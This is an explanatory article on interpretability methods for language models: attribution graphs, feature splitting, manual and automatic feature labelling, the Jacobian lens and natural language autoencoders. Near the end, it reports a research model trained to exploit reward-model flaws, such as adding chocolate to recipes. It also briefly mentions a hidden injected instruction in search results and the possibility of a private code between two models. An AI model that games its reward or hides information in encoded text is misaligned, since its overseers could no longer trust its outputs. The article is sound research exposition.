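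Even a clean split can leave out the general concept. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a model may use the concept of a punctuation mark while its dictionary has only features for commas, full stops and question marks. A graph would then show three separate mechanisms where the model has one. Narrow features also make prompts hard to compare, because the same mechanism can involve different features on different prompts. Researchers often compensate by grouping related features by hand. Smaller transcoders have more general features, but they capture less of the model's computation.

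### Neurons instead of features

Splitting and absorption come from training a dictionary, so another option is to use the model's own neurons as the units of the graph, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by using the MLP's outputs instead of the neurons inside it. Circuits built from the neurons were about 100 times smaller.

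Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether "The parents" leads to "are" or "is". They ranked the neurons by estimated importance, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons left the model's preference for the correct verb almost unchanged. Circuits of autoencoder features had to be about as large, so they were no sparser on this task. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, so the graph needs no error nodes for the MLPs.

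But a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", much like those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions in their dataset.

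Some of the 23 neurons have descriptions that fit their group only loosely. A neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as being about words ending in "un". The other 234 neurons were even less clear or less relevant to the story, and a reader who didn't already have the six groups in mind might not have found those groups.

Ameisen and colleagues used language models to score interpretability and found that transcoder features were substantially more interpretable than neurons. For that comparison, they set every neuron below a threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the simplest alternative, in which the neurons keep all their values. The objection is fair, but Arora and colleagues' main comparison measures how many units a circuit needs and how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, so it doesn't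 show that neurons are as easy to label. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, which is why their later pipeline, *ADAG*, groups and describes them automatically.

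## How do researchers label an abstract feature by hand?

To label an abstract feature, researchers gather several kinds of evidence, none of it decisive alone, and look for a description that fits all of it. Ameisen and colleagues use the texts on which the feature is active, the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and the features it connects to. They don't prescribe an order, but a sensible one is:

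1. Read examples of strong and weak activation.
2. Read the text before and after each highlighted token.
3. Read the lists of promoted and suppressed tokens.
4. Follow the strongest edges into and out of the feature.
5. Write a tentative label.
6. Test the label on prompts that differ in one respect.
7. Change the feature's activation and observe the effect.

The paper's three worked examples of abstract features all involve acronyms. The researchers used different evidence to label each one. They labelled one "continuing an acronym" and another "say _D", and tentatively labelled the third as suppressing acronyms.

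### Reading the examples

The viewer sorts a feature's examples from the strongest activation to almost none. Researchers can usually get a label from the strong examples and use the weak ones to see how far it extends. For example, one feature in the "say DA_" box of the acronym graph is most active in acronyms such as ERDA and JPDA. Near the bottom of its list are the names Rangda and Luda and a badly scanned auction notice for "TUISDAY". None of these is an acronym, but they all contain "da", as do the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. The weak examples therefore suggest that the feature is about the letters, which matter most often in acronyms. Other weak examples, such as CHICA, don't fit this wider label.

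A language model processes text from left to right, so only the text up to and including a highlighted token can have activated the feature. The text after the token can show what the feature helps to predict.

Researchers chose the label "continuing an acronym" from the examples alone. In each example, the text completes an acronym after an open bracket and the first letter or two, whatever those letters are. But the label doesn't mention the bracket, and the examples don't show whether the feature needs one. They also can't show whether the feature makes the model continue the acronym or only detects that one has started.

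The "say _D" feature is active at the start of acronyms whose second letter is D. The D hasn't appeared yet at that point, so the model must have inferred it from earlier text, probably from the full name that the acronym abbreviates. "Say" is therefore a reasonable word for the label.

### Reading the promoted and suppressed tokens

Many of the tokens that the "say _D" feature promotes have D as their second letter, which is consistent with the examples. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the feature's indirect effects, which aren't reflected in the list of promoted tokens.

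Some odd tokens may not matter. The same paper describes a feature that clearly promotes the number 15 but also has "gag", "duty" and "temper" among its top tokens. The researchers think such connections are a side effect of storing many features in the same space. These connections do little harm, because "duty" is almost never a plausible next word when the feature is active. A researcher can ignore a few strange tokens in an otherwise consistent list, although this makes it easier to dismiss real evidence against a label.

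The suppressed tokens are most useful for labeling the feature that seems to suppress acronyms, whose examples share little beyond capital letters. The tokens it suppresses most look like pieces of acronyms, and no acronym follows the highlighted text, as expected if the feature makes acronyms less likely. But the model can't yet have read what follows, so something earlier in the text must activate the feature. The researchers found no pattern there, so the label describes the feature's likely effect but not what activates it.

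The tokens a feature suppresses can also show that the label suggested by its examples is backwards. Lindsey and colleagues often saw late-layer features that are active just before a particular word but make that word less likely. One is active where "Austin" is the likely next word, so its examples suggest the label "say Austin", but it lowers the probability of "Austin". The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

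### Following the edges

Ameisen and colleagues don't mention edges when they explain the labels of the three abstract features. Edges can help when the other evidence is ambiguous, but each feature receives many small inputs, so the strongest few rarely explain it completely.

In the list of edges for the "say dag" feature, the three largest positive edges come from "say D_", "say _A" and "say DA_", which fit its label well. But the largest edge overall is negative, at −0.153, and comes from a layer-1 feature for an "n" at the start of a word. What appears to be the same feature raises "say DA_" by 0.045, and "say DA_" in turn raises "say dag". The "n" feature seems to lower "say dag" directly while raising it indirectly, and the labels don't explain why.

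### Writing a label and testing it

A label short enough to fit on a diagram can be ambiguous. The feature in the "say DA_" box is labeled "say _DA_" in the viewer. Both labels are correct, because DA follows the N in the full acronym, NDAG, but the prompt already contains the N, so the continuation starts with DA. "Say _D" is ambiguous in the same way, since D is the second letter of NDAG but the first letter the model still has to write.

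A tentative label predicts how the feature will behave on new text, so researchers can test it by changing one thing in a prompt. For the three acronym features, suitable tests might be:

| Label | Change to a prompt where the feature is active | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing an acronym | Remove the bracket before the acronym | Still active |
| Say _D | Replace "Digital" with "Coastal" in the organisation's name | Inactive |
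| Suppressing acronyms | Add a full name that the capitals abbreviate | Inactive |

If removing the bracket switched off the first feature, its label would need to mention brackets. In the second test, a feature for the second letter of any acronym would stay active, so the result would show whether that label or "say _D" fits better.

Ameisen and colleagues used a similar comparison to find features that matter because they are inactive. They gave the model one prompt about Michael Jordan and another about the invented "Michael Batkin", then focused on features active on at least one of the two. This way, they could find a feature that was inactive on one prompt if it was active on the other. They expect such pairs of prompts to be important in many analyses.

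### Grouping features into supernodes

Researchers usually label groups of features as well as single ones. For example, they group the three "digital" features in the acronym graph into one supernode because all three have positive edges to the same later features and their differences don't matter on this prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues have no single rule for grouping features. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push each later feature in the same direction. They call these groups "supernodes", describe them as a "not-very-principled abstraction" and leave readers to judge whether they make sense.

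The acronym graph shows how much discretion researchers have when they group features by hand. The supernode "say/continue an acronym" includes a layer-2 feature labelled "at the start of acronym" but not the layer-3 and layer-4 features with the same label, although their edges into "say DA_" are larger (0.023 and 0.018, compared with 0.013). Similarly, the "Digital" supernode doesn't include the feature for "digital" in compound nouns.

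After grouping, the diagram needs one edge between each pair of supernodes. Let $A_{ts}$ be the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from feature $s$, and let $e_t$ be the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. The edge from group $S$ to group $T$ is then

$$A_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} e_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} e_t}$$

The edge from $S$ to $T$ is a weighted average in which features that depend mainly on their own group count for less. Suppose $T$ has two features. One gets 0.9 of its input from outside the group, including 0.4 from $S$, and the other gets 0.3 from outside, including 0.1 from $S$. The edge is then $(0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.1)/1.2 = 0.325$, compared with a plain average of 0.25.

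In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections in the graph, but no method produced the full range of groups they needed. A likely reason is that each method uses one fixed measure of similarity, while the useful grouping depends on the prompt and the question. In a sentence about cameras, for example, "digital" might belong with features for photography, and its first letter would be irrelevant.

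A group's label also hides differences between its features that can matter in other prompts. One of the features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped under "Texas" is active on text about law and government in Texas. The connection to law is unimportant when the model names the state's capital, but it could be central in a prompt about a Texas court.

### Reversing the "Group" features

Ameisen and colleagues tested the acronym graph by setting every feature in a supernode to the negative of its original activation. If a feature normally adds a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the model's computation, reversing it adds $-\mathbf{v}$ instead. This is a change of $-2\mathbf{v}$, twice the change from switching the feature off. The researchers often need such strong interventions to change the output, probably because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

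The model originally gave "DAG" a probability of 99%. Reversing the "Group" features lowered "DAG" to 1% and raised "ADA" to 85%. "DAM" received 4%, "DAN" 3%, "DA" 2% and "DAQ" 1%. Of the other eight supernodes, two fell to 0% of their original activation and the rest stayed between 66% and 105%.

The graph predicts the loss of the G, as well as "DAM" and "DAN", which keep DA and change the last letter. "ADA" is more surprising, since it would make the acronym NADA. The label "say DA_" gives no reason to expect it, but that feature's list of promoted tokens does, because "ada" is at the top. The list also has "Dam" among its first ten tokens.

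Reversing the features for each of the other words weakened the corresponding letter features. "Say DA_" weakened when the researchers reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected from the graph. But reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output until the researchers set it to −5 times its original activation. They explain that "say _A" contains a single feature, while "say D_" contains six, and that "say _A" affects the output mainly through "say DA_". A weak effect at one strength therefore doesn't show that a label is wrong.

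Each intervention covers a range of layers, and for each supernode the researchers chose the range that reduced the probability of "DAG" most, which biases the results somewhat in the graph's favour. They also held attention patterns fixed, so the results leave out any effect the features have on attention.

Other researchers can run such tests on open models using software from Hanna and colleagues, which lets users annotate a graph and set its features to any value.

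### What an intervention leaves open

The "Group" experiment is good evidence that these features help to produce the G. But several labels would predict the same result. The features could respond to the word "group", to any word for an organisation, or to any word beginning with G. The activating examples support the first of these, and a change of prompt could check it:

| Possible label | Name ends in "Guild" | Name ends in "Company" |
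|---|---|---|
| The word "group" | Inactive | Inactive |
| A word for an organisation | Active | Active |
| A word beginning with G | Active | Inactive |

In the basketball graph, an intervention succeeded even though a label was partly wrong. Suppressing the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the answer and a smaller one on the "sport" supernode, which supports the claim that the two lie on separate paths. The "Michael Jordan" supernode includes the feature that is more active on "synergy" than on his name. The experiment measures what the group does on this prompt, so the result doesn't depend on the label.

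Replacing one feature with another is a stricter test, because the substituted feature's label has to predict a particular answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento", which ruled out many other labels for the substituted features. But the label "the government of California" would also have predicted that answer.

### Labels that come from the graph

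If researchers label a feature from its neighbours, they can't also use the label as evidence for the path between those neighbours. Suppose a feature has unclear examples, but its strongest input is "Digital" and its strongest output is "say DAG". A researcher might reasonably label it "say D_". The diagram would then read "Digital → say D_ → say DAG" and would seem to show a letter-by-letter mechanism. But the researcher inferred the middle label from the features on either side, and the feature might represent something else that the word and the acronym have in common.

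Supernodes can create the same problem. If researchers group features partly because they have similar edges, the group's consistent effect on later features is partly a result of how it was chosen.

Lindsey and colleagues choose their labels and groups before they measure the results of interventions, so they can't adjust the names to fit. A label chosen this way can still be wrong, and the interventions may not expose the mistake, because many of the predictions come from the graph's edges, which don't depend on the labels. An intervention's effects on directly connected features also match the edges almost automatically, so changes further along the path and in the output are better evidence.

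Researchers can use a feature's neighbours to suggest a label as long as other evidence confirms it. The best evidence comes from outside the graph. For example, if the supposed "say D_" feature is also active before D in unrelated acronyms, that supports its label without relying on this path.

### How accurate do labels need to be?

Ameisen and colleagues find that even imperfect labels for abstract features reveal significant structure in the graphs, but they worry that broad labels such as "harmful request" merge features with distinct roles. How accurate a label needs to be depends on the claim it supports.

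Rough labels are enough to support the acronym graph's main claim, that each word contributes a letter. The claim holds whether or not "say DA_" is strictly about acronyms, and whichever spelling of "digital" each feature responds to most. The tests are also rough, since the researchers typically change several features at once and check whether the effects go in the right direction. The graph makes much more detailed predictions about single features and layers.

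Rough labels are less useful for understanding refusals. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's "harmful request" features receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. They ask whether the model then makes a single yes-or-no decision to refuse or has separate representations for different reasons, such as danger and political sensitivity. Researchers can't answer this from a diagram with one box labelled "harmful request", because the box combines the features they would need to compare. They also can't see whether some of those features detect harm and others prepare the refusal.

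Labels that are good enough for a first diagram may need more work when researchers ask a different question. Lindsey and colleagues call their own labels "very rough interpretations" that miss a lot of detail, and direct readers to the examples behind them.

### The cost of manual work

Labelling and grouping take one to two hours for a typical graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can find key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, although validation can take longer. The forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* repeats an estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast that an experienced researcher needs about two hours. The post describes the work as inspecting many examples, grouping features by intuition and refining the groups by trial and error. Tan, Kabir and colleagues write in *Circuit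 Oracle* that experts need hours to turn a graph into an insight relevant to safety.

Two hours for a graph with 200 features allows 36 seconds for each, which is enough to glance at some examples but not to work through all seven steps. Researchers therefore have to reserve careful tests for the few features that matter most to their explanation. The estimates also understate the time needed to get a useful result, since only about a quarter of prompts gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight. If the other graphs took just as long, each success would take four to eight hours.

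Researchers can reuse a label when the same feature appears in another graph, but labelling every feature in advance isn't practical. At one minute per feature, labelling the 30 million features in Haiku's largest transcoder would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from their automated system's labels, but they generally found human labels more reliable.

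## How well do automatic labels of single features do, layer by layer?

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers have language models do most of the labeling. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on thousands of features in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The usual labels describe what activates a feature better than they describe its effect on the model's output, and labels based on evidence of both generally do better. It is less clear that labels get worse in the middle layers. The only trend with depth that Gur-Arieh and colleagues single out is that labels based on the tokens a feature promotes are weaker in early layers.

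### How a language model writes a label

The standard pipeline for automatic labeling runs a large body of text through the model and saves the excerpts on which each feature is most active. A second language model, the explainer, then reads a few of these excerpts, with the feature's activation beside each token, and writes a label. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2.

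The pipeline also works for cross-layer transcoders. The library that Draye and colleagues built reads around 10 million tokens, keeps the strongest excerpts for each feature and turns them into prompts for an explainer. They measure how well the library's transcoders reproduce the model and how fast the transcoders train, so their results don't show how accurate the labels are.

When several labels fit the same excerpts, choosing between them is as hard for an explainer as for a person, and the explainer may have less evidence. In the version that Gur-Arieh and colleagues reproduced, it gets only the five sentences on which the feature is most active. It would therefore miss the weak examples, such as "Luda", that suggest the "say DA_" feature isn't only about acronyms.

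### Three ways to score a label

Bills and colleagues scored their labels by simulation. They gave a language model the label and a text, and had it predict the feature's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a good label has to convey which tokens activate the feature and how strongly.

Detection is a less demanding test. A judge, usually another language model, reads the label and a shuffled set of excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active on unfinished acronyms in brackets, and the explainer has labelled it "abbreviations". The judge reads ten excerpts that activate the feature and ten random ones. It accepts nine of the activating excerpts and one of the random ones, so it is right about 18 of the 20 and the label scores 0.90.

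The same label for the same feature scores lower when near misses, such as completed acronyms and abbreviations outside brackets, replace the random excerpts. The judge still accepts nine of the activating excerpts but also accepts eight of the near misses. It is right about only 11 of the 20, a score of 0.55, when guessing would give 0.50. Random distractors test only whether a label has roughly the right subject, so near misses are needed to test whether it is precise.

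Even a label that scores 0.90 can mostly match excerpts that don't activate the feature. If the feature is active on one excerpt in 1,000, a set of 10,000 excerpts contains ten that activate it. The judge would accept nine of those and about 999 of the rest, so fewer than 1% of the excerpts that match the label would activate the feature. Testing with random distractors would also have failed to reveal the mistake about "_6 + _9" in the addition study. The wrong label, "sum ends in 5", is true of every sum on which that feature is active, and random text contains few other sums that end in 5.

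Simulation and detection test only what activates a feature. A steering test checks how the feature affects the model's output. Researchers raise the feature's activation, let the model write, and ask a judge whether the label matches the resulting text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues, which found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on interventions. The same set of labels could therefore look good or bad depending on the test. Puri, Jain and colleagues point out in *FADE* (2025) that the field still had no standard test.

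### Labels from what a feature does

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels written from three kinds of evidence:

- **Activating examples.** This is the standard pipeline, which they call MaxAct.
- **Promoted and suppressed tokens.** The explainer reads the 50 tokens that the feature's vector promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most, in much the same way as a researcher reads logit effects. They call this VocabProj.
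- **Measured changes in the output.** Software fixes the feature at a high activation while the model reads 32 random passages of 32 tokens each. It averages the change in every token's logit, and the explainer reads the tokens that changed most. They call this TokenChange.

Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes the feature's effects through later layers, because those layers run as usual. This should make TokenChange better suited to middle features, but it averages over random passages, and a middle feature's effect often depends on the prompt. Random passages rarely contain a sum, for example, so they would reveal little about the "_6 + _9" feature.

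The researchers drew 40 random features per layer from each of several sparse autoencoders, which covered the residual stream and the MLPs of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small. They also tested 80 neurons per layer from a version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

Each label then went through two tests. For the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature was more active, on average, on the first five. For the output test, the target model continued three short openings, such as "I think", at four settings of the feature, two raised and two lowered. A judge saw these 12 texts and two similar sets made by steering other features chosen at random, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

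One label in the study was "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". The model generated texts about a contagious new epidemic and an invasion of worms in a barn when the feature was raised, but about films and software when it was lowered. Half of the judge's evidence therefore had little to do with the label.

These are the percentages of labels that passed, averaged over all layers:

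| Label written from | Llama MLP, input | Llama MLP, output | GPT-2 residual stream, input | GPT-2 residual stream, output | GPT-2 MLP, input | GPT-2 MLP, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All the evidence together | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
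| The three labels joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

The margins of error are between 1.4 and 2.9 points. On the input side, examples clearly beat the two output-based methods. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the order reverses on the output side, but the pattern in the table is much weaker than that. The order does reverse for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, where examples scored 49.2%, VocabProj 56.5% and TokenChange 54.9%. For GPT-2's residual stream, however, the three methods are within about a point of one another, and for Llama's MLPs, VocabProj did slightly worse than examples.

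Combining the evidence helped more consistently. In all three cases, labels passed the input test more often when the explainer read the examples and both token lists together than when it read the examples alone. The gain was 16 points for GPT-2's residual stream. Joining the three labels into one was often better for the output test, but for GPT-2's MLPs neither combination did better on that test than VocabProj alone.

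Output tokens help to predict inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this is because they make the label longer and more detailed, which gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the feature. If so, part of the gain comes from the label's length, and the label may not describe the feature any more accurately.

The output scores are modest in absolute terms. If the judge recognises the right set for some of the labels and guesses on the rest, a score of 49.2% means that it recognised the right set for about 24% of them. The best labels for residual-stream features scored about 66%, or 49% after the same correction. For GPT-2's MLP features, labels from examples did no better than guessing.

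MLP features generally scored lower on the output test than residual-stream features. For GPT-2, the best result was 40.9% for MLP features, with labels written from both lists of tokens, and 47.2% for residual-stream features. Llama's MLP features reached 55.5%, still short of 66%. The researchers suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, which makes their features harder to steer. The study didn't include transcoders, but the transcoder features in attribution graphs also represent part of an MLP's output, so the lower MLP figures are probably the better guide to how automatic labels would do there.

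### When the two labels differ

To find out what combining labels adds, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input label, based on examples, with the output label, based on VocabProj, for 100 Gemma features. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear connection.

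A label sometimes needs to cover both the text that activates a feature and the output the feature promotes. For example, one feature is active on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the concept of war. In combination, these lead the model towards phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label for either side alone would be accurate but would miss this function, so the feature fits the definition of an abstract feature.

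In an attribution graph, labeling this feature "business competition" would make its edge to "war" look like a mistake, while labeling it "say war" would make its input from a company's name look strange. An explainer given evidence of both what activates a feature and what it promotes can describe both in the label. The researchers' prompt includes an example of such a label, for a neuron that activates on verbs ending in "ing" and promotes words for direction or movement.

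The 100 features were sampled at random from those whose labels had passed both tests, so the percentages probably overstate how often the two sides fit together. Half came from MLPs and half from the residual stream, and the researchers don't break the categories down by layer. If features like "war" are most common in the middle layers, combined labels should help most there, but averages over all layers can't show whether they do.

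### A low score doesn't always mean a hard feature

A label can fail because the feature has no simple description, the explainer saw the wrong evidence, or the test was unsuitable. The subtitle of *FADE*, "Why Bad Descriptions Happen to Good Features", refers to the second possibility.

For GPT-2's residual stream, labels written from examples failed the input test for 55.6% of features, while labels written from all the evidence failed for 39.6%, which accounts for the 16-point gain. The features were the same, so more than a quarter of the original failures came from the method of labelling. The choice among candidate labels matters too. For Llama's neurons, an elaborate procedure that writes several labels and keeps the one with the best simulation score raised the input score from 85.6% to 89.8%.

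The input test is also easier for some kinds of unit than for others. An autoencoder feature is inactive on almost all text, so with a useless label it will usually stay at zero on all ten sentences, and the label will fail. A neuron is nearly always slightly above or below zero, so even with a useless label, one set of sentences will have a higher average than the other by chance, and the label will pass about half the time. This probably explains part of the gap between the neurons' 85.6% and the autoencoder features' 40% to 57%. The same problem could distort a comparison between layers if features are active more often in some layers than in others.

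The test can also be lenient for sparse features. Suppose a feature reaches 3 on one of the five sentences that should activate it, and stays at zero on the other four and on the five that should not. The averages for the two groups are 0.6 and 0, so the label passes even though it was wrong about four of the five sentences that should activate the feature.

This test puts abstract features at a particular disadvantage. The sentence writer has instructions to use the words of the label and interpret it literally, which suits a label like "digital". But for the label "continuing an acronym", the writer might produce "NASA is a famous acronym", which contains the right word but no unfinished acronym in brackets. The feature would stay inactive, and the label would fail even though it was correct. The test could therefore give lower scores in the middle layers even if the labels there were as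 good as those in other layers.

The output test has a similar bias. It steers the feature at every token after a neutral opening such as "I think", where a feature that matters only in certain contexts may have no recognisable effect. The "war" feature would probably do well, since the model can start writing about war anywhere. A "correct answer" feature that works by directing attention in multiple-choice questions may show no effect, because the opening contains no answer options.

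The judge seems to be less of a problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had three graduate students do the output test for 100 features, and a statistical comparison supported using the language model in their place. Separately, six students rated the labels of 100 features directly. The methods ranked in mostly the same order as in the automatic tests, although VocabProj did slightly worse on outputs.

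### Is there a dip in the middle layers?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues break their scores down by groups of layers and point out that the output scores of VocabProj are worse in early layers and gradually improve with depth. If automatic labels were worst for abstract features, and most abstract features were in the middle layers, scores should instead fall in those layers and recover towards the end.

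This rise makes sense because VocabProj uses much the same calculation as logit effects, which are also easiest to interpret near the end of the model. Middle features should therefore be harder to label from their promoted tokens than late ones but easier than early ones.

The other methods' pass rates could still dip at some layers, but the paper's discussion doesn't mention it, and small differences would be hard to detect. With 40 features from one layer of one autoencoder and a pass rate of about 50%, the margin of error is ±15 points. Pooling nine neighbouring layers from two autoencoders gives 720 features and a margin of about ±4 points, which is enough to detect a large dip but not to tell which layer it is in.

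A dip might also be real but have little to do with label quality. Arad and colleagues' input and output scores are both low between the early and late layers of Gemma-2, but those scores compare lists of single tokens and involve no labels. Although the simplest evidence is weakest in those layers, an explainer that reads whole sentences could still find a good label.

Ameisen and colleagues' remark that abstract features take more work isn't evidence of a dip either, because it is about labelling by hand, and a label that took ten minutes may be as accurate as one that took ten seconds. An automatic pipeline spends about the same effort on every feature, so we can reasonably expect its labels to be less accurate for harder features. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues' scores neither confirm this nor rule it out, and they come from autoencoders and neurons instead of transcoders.

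### Labels without activating examples

Output-based methods need less computation because they don't search a large body of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the MLP features of Gemma-2-2B, the standard pipeline needs about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and about 400 times as much as TokenChange. These estimates are for a small sample of text, and the difference grows with larger samples.

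These methods can also label features that seem never to be active, which are called dead features. The researchers used the output-based labels and tokens of 1,850 dead features to write prompts that might activate them. In the residual stream, 62% of the dead features activated on at least one prompt, compared with 9% in MLPs.

This shows that many "dead" features can be active, but it is weaker evidence that their labels are correct. Each feature had about 1,600 chances to activate, most of them random combinations of tokens from its lists. Prompts with just one such token activated 73% of the revived features, while sentences that a language model wrote to fit the labels activated only 12%.

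The output-based methods can describe a feature only through tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to struggle with features that words don't express naturally, such as those for positions. Features that track how far a line of text has run are an example, because no list of promoted tokens would suggest a label like "roughly 35 to 55 characters into the line".

### A word list that suits the middle layers

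The Jacobian lens could improve on VocabProj for middle features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents it as a refinement of the logit lens, which assumes that all layers represent information in the same way. For each layer $\ell$, the Jacobian lens has a matrix $J_\ell$ that converts a small change in the residual stream at that layer into its average effect on the final residual stream.

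The paper uses this matrix to read residual streams, but the calculation also works for a single vector. For a feature that writes the vector $\mathbf{v}$ at layer $\ell$, the two lists of tokens would come from

$$\text{logit lens: } W_U\,\mathbf{v} \qquad\qquad \text{Jacobian lens: } W_U\,J_\ell\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and both formulas leave out normalisation. The earlier example of a middle feature that raises the logit for "large" by 6, but only through a later feature, shows the difference. The logit lens gives an effect of 0. If the later feature is active on every prompt, the Jacobian lens gives the correct effect of 6.

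If the later feature is active on only a tenth of the prompts, the average effect falls to 0.6, and "large" may not stand out from tokens that the feature promotes slightly on every prompt. The researchers average deliberately, to find what the model is generally disposed to output rather than what it outputs in one context. But averaging makes the lens less suitable for features whose effects depend on the prompt.

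The lens finds abstract content in the middle layers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug, a protein sequence or search results that contained a hidden instruction, the lens's words at intermediate layers referred to the bug, the protein's function and the attempted manipulation. The lens works best for finding concepts in the middle layers because its readings are less informative at both ends of the model.

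Some middle features are still hard to name. The basic version of the lens has vectors only for single-token concepts, and the researchers report that most of the model's features lie outside the space these vectors describe. A feature for "the second letter of the acronym is D" may well be one of them.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces whole sentences instead of a list of words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a residual stream $\mathbf{h}$ from one layer in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover $\mathbf{h}$.

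The researchers first train both models on summaries of texts, written by Claude, so that the verbalizer starts out with readable prose. They then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that let the reconstructor produce a vector $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ close to the original. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

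Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average residual stream, so a description with no information would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

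Interventions provide further support. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers took the NLA's description at one token of the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the residual stream. The model then gave odd numbers more often. As in the "Sacramento" experiment, the edit doesn't mention the new answer, so it can't have worked just by promoting that word. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt changed with small details of the set-up.

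The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's description included a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

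One experiment compared NLAs from two depths of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models favour this. The output of an NLA from just before the middle of the model mentioned the general idea of exploiting reward models. The output of an NLA from two-thirds of the way through didn't, though it often mentioned the specific habits. The abstract concept was therefore easier to put into words near the middle than later on.

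A sparse autoencoder at the same middle layer produced features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea. The comparison with the NLA isn't quite even. The researchers trained both tools on ordinary text, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained some information about reward-model flaws. Still, a concept can be present in the residual stream without having its own feature to label.

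### Using an NLA on a single feature

An NLA describes a whole residual stream at once, but an attribution graph needs a label for each feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions agreed strongly with the autoencoder features active on the same text, though the comparison was imprecise because the descriptions tend to be more specific than the features. This agreement is evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but it doesn't provide a label for any single feature.

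Neuronpedia has tried giving the verbalizer a single feature's vector in place of a residual stream. It describes this shortcut as unscientific, because NLAs are trained only on complete residual streams, which combine many features. The feature's vector also has to be scaled up to the magnitude of a complete residual stream, because the verbalizer takes inputs of a fixed magnitude. The verbalizer will write a fluent description even for an input unlike those it was trained on.

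Readers also can't use the best check for false details, which is to compare the NLA's description with the text the model had just processed. That works for a residual stream, but a feature's vector comes from no particular text. Readers have to go back to the activating examples, which the method was supposed to replace. Researchers can still get an idea from an NLA label that they wouldn't get from the examples, and then test it with detection or steering like any other label.

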